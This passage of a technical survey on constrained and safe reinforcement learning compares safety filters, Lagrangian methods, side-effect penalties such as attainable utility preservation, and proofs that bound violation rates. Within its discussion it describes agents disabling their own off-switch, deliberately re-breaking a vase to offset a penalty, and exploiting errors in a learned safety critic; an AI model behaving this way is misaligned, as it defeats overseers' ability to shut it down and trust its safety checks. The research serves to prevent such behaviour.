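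Training on the joint reward alone also removes the veto, so a large enough reward would again outweigh the penalty. The two approaches can be combined, as in Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, which uses both a blocking threshold and a penalty. They object to a fixed filter around an agent that has learned nothing about violations.

Neufeld's Pac-Man tests compare a filter, training on violations, and both together. The game has a 5-by-3 grid and one ghost, which the player must not eat even though it is worth 200 points. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. The filter removed forbidden actions only during the test games.

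| Training | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Reward and violations | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Reward and violations | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play. Neufeld compares it to a car that reaches the gate of a road before there is any sign that the road is private, and has to turn back. An agent trained on violations would have chosen another road from the start. With training alone, the agent still ate one ghost in every seven games, even though strict priority should in theory have prevented all avoidable violations. The theory assumes exact forecasts, which the agent evidently had not learned. With both the filter and training, the agent ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when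 it accidentally collided with a ghost just as the ghost became edible.

This is good evidence for combining the two, but the filter did poorly because the agent never trained with it and so could not adapt. In Recovery RL, the task policy trains with the filter in place and learns which proposed actions will be blocked. Neufeld's tests also do not address Bajgar and Horenovsky's main worry, because the filter applied logical rules to the exact facts of a tiny game, which left the agent almost nothing to exploit. Testing their argument would require a learned filter that makes errors and an agent capable of finding them.

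In a different combination, Haroon and colleagues train their agent with the override in place and subtract 100 points each time the agent triggers it. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, no longer triggered the override in testing. With PPO, another standard algorithm, the pendulum agent either waited as little as possible between inputs or kept triggering the override.

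Penalising the agent for triggering the filter is reasonable when the filter relies on well-understood physics. It is risky with a learned critic, because the agent can avoid the penalty either by avoiding danger or by finding dangerous actions that the critic scores as safe. Designers who use a learned critic should penalise violations that people or sensors have confirmed, and check regularly for violations that the filter let through.

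### Choosing a method

A Lagrangian method is the natural choice when the requirement is a budget on average cost, while a rule based on Q_C suits requirements that apply to each decision. Such a rule can also meet a budget on average cost, but it usually leaves some of the budget unused, as when the courier takes the pavement on every trip.

Errors in the critic affect each method differently. If every forecast is half its true value, a higher λ can compensate, and strict priority is unaffected because the actions keep the same order. But a threshold of 0.05 would allow true risks of up to 0.1. A designer who trusts the critic's ranking but not its numbers should therefore avoid a fixed threshold, or first compare the forecasts with measured violation rates.

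Finally, an agent trained with penalties or multipliers learns by committing violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in real gardens. A filter can prevent many of these violations, but only if its critic has already learned from earlier records or in a setting where violations do little harm. The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. On the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the results of penalty and Lagrangian methods depended strongly on the penalty weight, while Recovery RL worked over a range of thresholds.

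| Method | Suitable requirement | What it needs from the critic | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A known price per violation, or a limit on the violation rate when the range of returns is known | Nothing, if the program subtracts the penalty for each observed violation | Frequent at first, so train where they do little harm |
| Lagrangian | A budget on average cost | Sensible differences between actions; λ can correct an error of scale but not a missing hazard | Frequent until λ has risen, and again whenever it swings too low |
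| Threshold or recovery policy | A limit on the risk of each decision | Accurate forecasts near the threshold, and early enough warning to recover | Few if the critic has learned from earlier violations, otherwise many |
| Strict priority | The fewest possible violations, whatever the return | A correct ranking of the safest actions; a tolerance helps with small errors | Frequent until the ranking is right, unless the critic has earlier data |
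| Remaining budget in the state | A limit on the total cost of every episode | Forecasts for each level of the remaining budget | Up to the limit by design, and more while the agent is learning |

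## Penalising side effects with auxiliary value functions

A cost signal covers only the violations that someone thought to label. A courier robot could also flatten a flower bed or jam a gate, and no designer can list every such accident in advance. One response is to penalise large changes of any kind. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), measures the size of a change by how much it alters the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

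The reasoning is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. Designers who later find that they wrote the wrong reward function can correct it, but this helps only if the agent can still do what they wanted. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

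### From auxiliary goals to a penalty

AUP works in four steps:

1. The designer chooses auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N, for goals the agent is not pursuing. These can be random numbers attached to states.
2. For each one, the agent learns a value function Q_i(s, a), the highest discounted total of R_i that it could collect after taking action a.
3. The agent compares this value with Q_i(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step.
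4. The program adds up the absolute differences, divides by the total value of doing nothing, and subtracts λ times the result from the task reward.

The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Here λ is a fixed weight. Each Q_i is calculated as if the agent will switch to the best policy for goal i, although it never does. This would be an error in a cost critic, but AUP is meant to measure what the agent could do.

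Suppose nobody has told the courier robot that gardens are private. Its routes have the same returns as before, but it stays in the neighbourhood after the delivery and could start another task. The designer picks two auxiliary goals, fetching flowers from the garden and taking empty crates back to the depot. If the robot crosses the garden, it tramples most of the flowers and ends up closer to the crates.

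| Action | Value for flowers | Value for crates | Total change | Divided by 10 | Return minus penalty at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private garden | 1 | 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Pavement | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Long way | 5.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.5 |

The robot takes the pavement. With λ below 4, it would cross the garden.

Dividing by the value of doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, but adding a constant to those rewards still changes it. With γ = 0.996, which Turner and colleagues use, adding 1 to both auxiliary rewards at every step raises each auxiliary value by 250. The garden's penalty before weighting then falls from 0.6 to 6/510, or about 0.01, although nothing about the garden has changed. The paper also allows designers to divide by the penalty for some mild action, which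 avoids this problem.

### How the penalty differs from Q_C

Q_C predicts how much labelled violation will follow from the agent's own behaviour. The AUP penalty measures change in the agent's ability and needs no labels, so it can discourage accidents that nobody foresaw. But it does not distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones. The penalty would be the same if the garden's owner had asked the robot to clear the flower bed.

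AUP can also miss a violation that changes little. Suppose the robot crosses the garden without touching a flower, so that the two values are 6 and 5. The penalty is then 1 point at λ = 10, so the garden scores 9 and the pavement scores 7. The robot trespasses because trespassing hardly affects what it can do later. AUP can miss reading someone's letters for the same reason. A designer who can label some violations should therefore keep a separate cost for them and use AUP only for the rest.

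### Counting the states that remain within reach

AUP builds on relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, introduced. Their penalty does not need auxiliary rewards. It uses the average loss of access to all possible states:

penalty = average over all states x of max( 0, reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x) )

Here s is the current state and s′ is the state used for comparison. The value of reach(s, x) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get from s to x, and 0 if it cannot get there. AUP can reproduce this measure if it has one auxiliary goal for each state and penalises only losses.

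Averaging over states solves a problem with an older penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can return to an earlier state. Once the agent has broken one vase, that penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing to it. In a test from 2017, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box right, where it stays movable, or down, where it gets stuck in a corner. The agent cannot restore the starting state in either case, so the older penalty is the same for both moves. Relative reachability gives the downward push a larger penalty because that push makes more states unreachable.

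The exact method compares every pair of states. A world with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs, so Krakovna and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond small grids and suggest using a representative sample of states.

### What to compare with

The penalty depends on the baseline, which is the state the agent uses for comparison. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and show it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that uses this baseline takes the dish off the belt.

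An inaction baseline is instead the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off the belt. In the inaction baseline the vase is broken, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt so that it falls and breaks. This is called offsetting.

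AUP uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. It penalises the agent only once for saving the vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is to simulate the results of acting and of doing nothing several steps ahead, with the agent doing nothing further in either case, but this requires a model of the environment.

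Even with such simulations, the agent may not prevent the delayed effects of its earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline of doing nothing includes a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

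For this reason, the 2020 paper returns to a baseline that runs from the start. To prevent offsetting, it suggests rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, not just for saving it. This seems reasonable, but it relies on the designer to specify the task reward correctly, and AUP was developed because designers often fail to do that.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. The 2018 paper describes a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone has to define such a baseline for each task.

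### Penalising gains as well as losses

Relative reachability penalises only losses of ability, while AUP also penalises gains, even though a more capable agent is usually more useful. Turner and colleagues explain the choice with the example of an agent whose operators are about to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, it will be switched off and unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch counts as a gain in ability. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

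Timing also matters here. Suppose the agent has two steps to disable the switch, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because Q_i is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, so the penalty is tiny unless the agent simulates several steps of inaction.

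Krakovna and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses would. In the courier example, the robot is penalised for being closer to the crates, even though this harms nobody.

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five small gridworlds. The agent should not wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, return a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. Most AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary goals and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment.

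| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
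| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only the full version of AUP passed every test. The comparison supports AUP's design choices more than its auxiliary goals, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass if it used the same baseline and penalised gains.

Designers must still choose the penalty weight λ carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, which made the penalty equal to λ. The task reward was 1, so agents with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent completes its task. In their 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues instead picked the weight that scored best on a hidden measure of safe performance, but a designer who cannot list the side effects has no such measure.

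### Rewarding the ability to do a later task

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues replaces the penalty with an auxiliary reward. The agent is trained as if it will receive an unknown second task when it finishes the first, and it earns the auxiliary reward for being able to complete that second task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. The value of a task that takes n steps is γⁿ.

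On its own, this reward leads to interference, because an agent that saves the sushi can do more with it later. The paper therefore adds a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. If the reference agent needs m steps for the task, the value becomes

γ^max(n, m)

With γ = 0.9, a task that takes the agent two steps and the reference agent four is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so the agent gains nothing by being closer. A task that the reference agent cannot complete is worth nothing. The paper proves that in a world without randomness, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than doing nothing, which removes the incentive to interfere. It does not settle whether this holds when there is randomness. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of occasions, the comparison should use what this particular visitor would have done, which nobody can know outside a simulator.

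The tests used five gridworlds, including puzzles in which the agent collects coins and should not push boxes into corners. A reward for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible step. In the two-coin puzzle, an agent with this reward caused two side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no auxiliary reward. The exact future-task method caused none. Estimating the values with a neural network lost part of that benefit, with 0.53 side effects per episode. However, the network could handle the three-coin puzzle, on which the exact method ran out of memory, and it caused 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 without the method.

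### Random goals and larger worlds

Surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough for the penalty to work in the gridworlds. If the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would need an enormous number of goals before one happened to involve the crate. Turner and colleagues take this result as evidence that the values are correlated, because an accident that blocks one goal usually blocks many.

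The gridworlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and stated that AUP needed further research before it could handle large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, while the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells that the reward ignored.

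The experiment used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the world into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning the value function for this reward and then trained on the penalised task. The table compares the result with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

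| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Creating cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

A simpler penalty, on the number of cells that differ from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, but also to less reward. In these tasks only the agent changes anything, so the starting state is a good baseline. AUP's advantage is clearest when the environment also changes on its own. When new cells appeared at random, the simpler penalty usually left the agent with no reward.

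The tests used the agents' training environments, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more environments. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals did not bring the improvement that the gridworld results had suggested. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead trained a separate safety agent on SafeLife's own side-effect signal, which amounts to learning from labels. In their review of such penalties, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) called the initial results promising but found that important challenges remained.

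### Using other people's values

All these penalties protect the agent's own options, but what matters is usually the effect on others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made the point that a side effect everyone likes is no reason for concern. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore use value functions that belong to other agents. When the acting agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

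γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function of someone who will use the environment next, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much weight others get relative to the agent's own reward, which has a weight of 1 here.

One experiment has two agents in a workshop with a single key. In a version where both act at the same time, the first agent receives an extra reward of α₂ times the second agent's rewards. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second agent scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90. If α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers its own score by 8 points and raises the second's by 8.

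In an example similar to the courier's, an agent can take a short cut through a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone crosses it. If the owner's weight α₂ is 0, the agent crosses. If it is 1, the agent goes round. If it is 10, the agent also gives up 50 points to build a fence that forces a third agent to go round, because the third agent's crossing would count as a loss of 200. Building the fence goes beyond respecting the owner's right, since it restricts what someone else can do.

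To discourage harm without rewarding help, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Improving another agent's prospects beyond their starting level then adds no reward. But if those prospects would have worsened anyway, preventing this still raises the reward, so the variant can lead the acting agent to interfere, as can any penalty with a starting-state baseline.

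This approach can penalise a trespass that damages nothing if the owner's value function includes a dislike of trespass. Someone has to supply that information, which is itself a form of labelling. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open where realistic value functions would come from and how to compare their values between people. They also warn that an agent may avoid finishing its task, because it receives the extra reward for its effects on others only at the end, and that reward can be negative.

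*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and averages the losses over several value functions. It ignores gains, as did the penalties that failed the off-switch test in 2019. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and future tasks protect the agent's own options. It requires the agent to avoid harming the person in its care before pursuing its own objective.

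*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalises recognised harm directly, in a setting where language-model agents do each other favours that may harm an absent team. In cases designed as traps, the penalty cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the safety gain came from helping less.

### Adjusting the weight from observed violations

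Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address three weaknesses of AUP: the agent must learn a value function for every auxiliary goal, nobody knows how to choose λ, and the violation rate has no guarantee. They replace the value functions with any set of scores, such as ratings from small language models. As in AUP, the penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a default action. After each action, the program uses the observed loss, which is between 0 and 1, to adjust λ much as a Lagrangian method does, with a step size η and a target average loss α. Unlike Lagrangian training, this happens while the agent is in use.

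If λ starts at 0, the average loss over T steps exceeds α by at most (λ_safe/η + 1)/T, where λ_safe is a weight at which the agent always takes the default action. With η = 0.1 and λ_safe = 1, the excess is at most 0.11 after 100 steps. The proof requires that the default action never causes a loss and that every other action differs from it in at least one score. If a harmful action gets the same score as the default from every overseer, no weight will rule it out.

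One test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with ethical choices. One language model rated how useful each action was, and a smaller model, called five times, rated it on concerns such as honesty and fairness. Over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without the penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% and the average reward was 39.5, not far above the 35 for always taking the default.

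The guarantee requires labels again, because the program has to observe a loss after each action. In this experiment a language model counted the violations, and its counts also determined the default action, so the reported rates depend on what that model counted as a violation. Overman and Bayati add that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after a loss.

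## What can be proved about the violation rate

Experiments show how often an agent broke a constraint on the tasks tested, while a theorem covers every task that meets its assumptions. One such theorem is the bound for a fixed penalty, but it applies only to the policy with the highest penalised return, which training may never find. Other theorems cover the policies that training produces along the way or at the end.

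| What the theorem covers | What it limits | Main assumptions | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy update | Discounted expected cost | Exact cost estimates for the old policy | Covered, but the limit is usually too loose to use |
| A training run, with cancelling | Total expected cost | A multiplier that grows more slowly than the number of rounds | Covered |
| A training run, without cancelling | Total expected cost above the budget | Few enough states and actions to list in a table | Not covered |
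| Every policy in a training run | Expected cost of each policy | As above, plus a known safe policy | Not covered |
| The final policy | Discounted expected cost | A table or a simple formula for the policy | Not covered |
| Policies that pass a check in every state | Expected cost | Exact costs and transition probabilities | Only approximately |
| Updates with a pessimistic critic | Failure probability | Known critic errors | Critic errors not covered |
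| Policies trained in a learned model | Expected cost over a short horizon | Known limits on the model's average errors | Covered if those limits are known |

Most of these theorems bound expected cost. Such a bound also limits the violation rate if the cost is undiscounted and every violation has a cost of at least 1, but discounting weakens the limit on the violation rate.

### After a single update

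CPO, which limits the size of each policy update, comes with a guarantee for the policy that the update produces. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the problem that the program has to predict the cost of a new policy π′ from data collected under the old policy π. An exact formula relates the two:

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

Here A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy π, and the average is over the states that π′ would visit and the actions it would choose there. The program can calculate π′'s action probabilities, but it has data only from the states that π visited, so CPO averages over those states instead.

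This makes no difference for the courier, because every trip starts at the depot and has one decision. If the courier crosses the garden on 40% of trips, its expected cost is 0.092, and the prediction for crossing on one trip in six is exactly 0.05. With several decisions per trip, the prediction can be wrong, because a courier that enters a lane more often also reaches the garden at its end more often, and the old data contain few visits to that garden.

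CPO limits the error by keeping the two policies close. It measures their difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if both give every action the same probability. If the average divergence is at most κ, the step size, then

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2κ) × γ × A_max / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. The new policy can exceed the budget by an amount that grows with the square root of the step size and grows much faster as γ approaches 1. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up errors over the remaining steps, and the other arises because each changed action can alter all the states that follow.

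With a step size of κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, the allowed excess is about 1,400. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out no possible discounted cost. A_max may be much smaller when the policies are similar, but even with A_max = 0.01 the allowed excess is 14. Reducing the excess to 0.05 with A_max = 1 would require a step size of about 10⁻¹¹.

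Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that keeps every later policy within the budget if the first one is. The update counts the possible error as part of each new policy's cost. They expect its steps to be too small in practice, so CPO uses a fixed step size and can therefore exceed the budget.

The bound holds for any kind of policy, including neural networks, but only if the advantages are known and each update is solved exactly. The practical version estimates the advantages from samples and approximates the cost with a linear function. If this leaves the policy so far over the limit that no small step can correct it, the next update only reduces the cost. To leave some margin, Achiam and colleagues usually added the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. In five combinations of simulated robot and task, CPO kept the constrained cost close to the limit.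 This result supports the method, but the bound does not explain it, because the bound would have allowed far worse results.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a constraint based on Cantelli's inequality, which uses the mean and variance of a quantity to limit the probability of a high value. On the pavement, the courier's cost has a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0196, so the violation probability is at most 0.0196/(0.0196 + 0.98²) = 0.02, which is also its exact value. The constraint addresses the violation rate more directly than a limit on the mean does. However, the worst-case bound still loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the step size shrinks, and it leaves out estimation errors.

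### Adding up the excess over a training run

Instead of judging each update, one can add up the excess cost over K episodes, where π_k is the policy used in episode k. There are two ways to do this:

- signed sum: Σ ( J_C(π_k) − d )
- one-sided sum: Σ max( 0, J_C(π_k) − d )

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that errors can cancel in the signed sum. In the courier's multiplier cycle, for example, every six rounds include one trip across the garden, which is 0.15 over the budget, and five on the pavement, each 0.03 under it. After 600 rounds of one trip each, the signed sum is 0 and the one-sided sum is 15.

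Whether cancelling matters depends on the purpose of the limit. The violation rate of each policy is at most its expected cost, so the expected number of episodes with a violation is at most dK plus the signed sum. In 600 trips the courier commits about 30 violations, as many as if every trip had a risk of 0.05. A designer who wants to limit the total harm during training can therefore use the signed sum. That sum is not enough if the designer will deploy the policy from the last round, or if the people harmed in one round gain nothing from a lower risk in the next.

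For Lagrangian methods, a limit on the signed sum follows from the update of λ alone. As shown earlier, the average expected cost over T rounds exceeds d by at most λ_T/(ηT). The derivation uses no property of the policy, so the bound also holds for neural networks. Shmueli and Shperberg prove a version for costs measured in real episodes by several programs running in parallel. A team that loses all its units quickly also finishes its episode sooner, so the order in which results arrive can depend on their cost. With W parallel programs, this distorts the expected total by at most 2(W − 1) times the highest possible episode cost, which becomes negligible over a long run.

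This result does not limit how many episodes exceed the budget, and it requires λ to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In the paper's two-action example, λ grows as fast as the number of rounds, so the bound allows an average cost of 1, which is what the agent incurs.

To limit the one-sided sum, Efroni and colleagues use a different kind of algorithm. In each episode:

1. The program works out which costs, rewards and transition probabilities are consistent with the data so far.
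2. Among these possibilities, it finds the most favourable one and the best policy within the budget for it.
3. It follows this policy for one episode and adds the results to the data.

The policy is within the budget under the favourable assumptions, so its true excess can be no larger than the remaining uncertainty about the places it visits. Each visit reduces that uncertainty. Since this limits every episode's excess separately, the proof does not need a cautious episode to compensate for a risky one. With high probability,

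one-sided sum ≤ constant × √( S × N × H⁴ × K ), apart from logarithmic factors

where S is the number of states, N the number of possible transitions between them, and H the number of steps per episode. The total excess can keep growing, but only with the square root of the number of episodes. After 100 times as many episodes, the limit on the total is about 10 times higher and the limit on the average excess is a tenth of what it was.

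Efroni and colleagues could prove only the weaker, signed result for their Lagrangian algorithms and left open whether the stronger one was possible. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) were the first to show that it was, using a Lagrangian algorithm whose one-sided sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The algorithm relies on regularisation terms, which make the policy and multiplier change gradually.

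The courier example shows why this can help. Suppose the courier receives the standard bonus for random behaviour, with a weight of 0.1. It then crosses the garden on 55% of trips at λ = 11, 17% at λ = 12 and 3% at λ = 13. Without the bonus, it switches from always crossing to never crossing at λ = 11.1. With the bonus, a suitable λ can therefore produce a mixture close to the optimal one, and a small error in λ no longer changes the route on every trip.

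### Staying within the budget from the first episode

A stronger guarantee limits every policy used in training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove one for a designer who already knows a policy π₀ with an expected cost c₀ below the budget. The difference d − c₀ is the slack. With probability at least 1 − ω, their algorithm satisfies

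J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every episode k from 1 to K

while the total return it loses compared with the best policy grows only with √K. The designer chooses ω, the probability that the guarantee fails.

The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs. To each cost estimate it adds a margin that shrinks as the number of visits grows. It follows the safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is below the midpoint between c₀ and d. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

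Suppose the courier robot will make a million trips, the long way is known to be safe, and the guarantee must hold with 95% confidence. Under the paper's formulas, the robot has to take the long way about 132,000 times before the margin is small enough for it to try another route. After that, it may try an unknown route on about one trip in 360, and more often as it gathers data. A designer could use smaller margins, but the proof would no longer apply.

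Liu and colleagues use "zero constraint violation" to mean that no policy has an expected cost above the budget. Violations can still occur. A courier that uses its whole budget of 0.05 on each of 10,000 trips commits about 500 violations. The guarantee does limit every policy's violation rate, because costs are undiscounted and each of the courier's violations has a cost of 1.

This safety reduces the agent's return by an amount that depends on the slack. In the main term of the bound, halving the slack doubles the lost return. With a budget of 0, no policy has any slack, so the theorem does not apply. This matters for rights, because many people would ask for a limit of zero. Efroni and colleagues' one-sided bound requires only that some policy meets the budget, so it covers a budget of 0, but it allows violations while the agent is learning.

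Liu and colleagues' second algorithm is for designers who know that a policy with cost c₀ exists but do not know the policy itself. It is a Lagrangian method that tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks over time. With high probability, the signed sum stays below a constant however long training lasts, and that constant grows roughly with the inverse square of the slack. Because episodes under the budget can still offset episodes over it, a late policy may exceed the budget.

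All these proofs assume that the program can list every state and action in a table. Liu and colleagues mention work by Ding and colleagues that extends the √K rate for lost return and constraint violation to some larger problems, where linear functions of known features replace the table, but the theory does not cover neural networks.

### The final policy and the number of episodes

Many older theorems about Lagrangian methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, which draws one policy at random before each episode. The courier's cycle meets its budget when treated as such a mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the policy drawn may be far over the budget. A last-iterate result applies only to the final policy.

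Their method adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian, as in the courier example where λ settled at 11.1. In every round, a solver has to find a policy whose score is close to the highest possible, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t² in round t. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², the final policy π satisfies

J_R(π) ≥ best return within the budget − ε  and  J_C(π) ≤ d + ε

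Here ε is the accuracy the designer wants for both the return and the cost. Both are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so standard results for augmented Lagrangians apply.

The theorem assumes that such a solver exists. Lu and colleagues supply one for policies stored in a table and for log-linear policies, whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. The total number of gradient evaluations, which calculate how to adjust the policy, is then proportional to 1/ε⁶, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by a million. In practice, each gradient would also take many episodes to estimate. For neural networks, Lu and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

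The final policy may still exceed the budget by ε, but if there is slack, the designer can correct for this by training with a budget of d − ε. With ε = 0.01, the courier would train with a budget of 0.04 and end at 0.05 or less. The best return within the tighter budget is about 0.11 lower. The theorem discounts costs, so its limit on the violation rate is weaker if violations can come late.

Sample complexity is the number of episodes that an algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy. If the one-sided bound limits the total excess over K episodes to C√K, a policy drawn at random from the run has an average excess of at most C/√K, which is below ε once K is larger than C²/ε². In Efroni and colleagues' bound, C² is proportional to S × N × H⁴. A grid of 100 squares with four moves, two possible outcomes for each move and 10 steps per episode has S = 100, N = 800 and H = 10. For ε = 0.01, the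 formula gives 8 trillion episodes, before constants and logarithms.

This is an upper limit for the hardest problem of that size. Most problems need far fewer episodes, but the limit is too high for anyone to certify a robot with such a theorem.

A known safe policy can keep the agent within its budget during these episodes, but the number of episodes needed to approach the best return grows with the inverse square of the slack. If the courier's designer knew only that the pavement was safe, the slack would be 0.03 instead of 0.05, and the limit on the number of episodes would be about 2.8 times as high.

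### A check in every state

Lyapunov functions turn a budget for the whole episode into a separate condition for each state. Efroni and colleagues name Chow and colleagues (2018) as the source of this approach for constrained problems. A Lyapunov function L assigns each state an allowance for future cost, which is never negative. The policy must satisfy two conditions:

L(s₀) ≤ d for the starting state s₀

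E[ c + γL(s′) ] ≤ L(s) in every state s

The second condition requires the allowance in each state to cover the expected cost of the next step and the discounted allowance for whatever state follows. Applying it repeatedly gives

L(s₀) ≥ E[ c₀ + γL(s₁) ] ≥ E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²L(s₂) ] ≥ …

so the policy's expected cost is at most L(s₀), and therefore at most d.

The choice of allowances also affects the return. In the courier example, the courier can stay on a street or enter a lane, which leads to a garden with probability 0.1. Trampling the flower bed there has a cost of 1. The budget is 0.05, with no discounting. With an allowance of 0.5 in the garden, the courier can always enter the lane but can trample the flower bed on at most half of its visits to the garden. With an allowance of 1, it can trample the flower bed on every visit but can enter the lane on at most half of its trips. At these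 limits, both policies have an expected cost of 0.05, but with the returns used earlier, the first returns 8 and the second 8.15.

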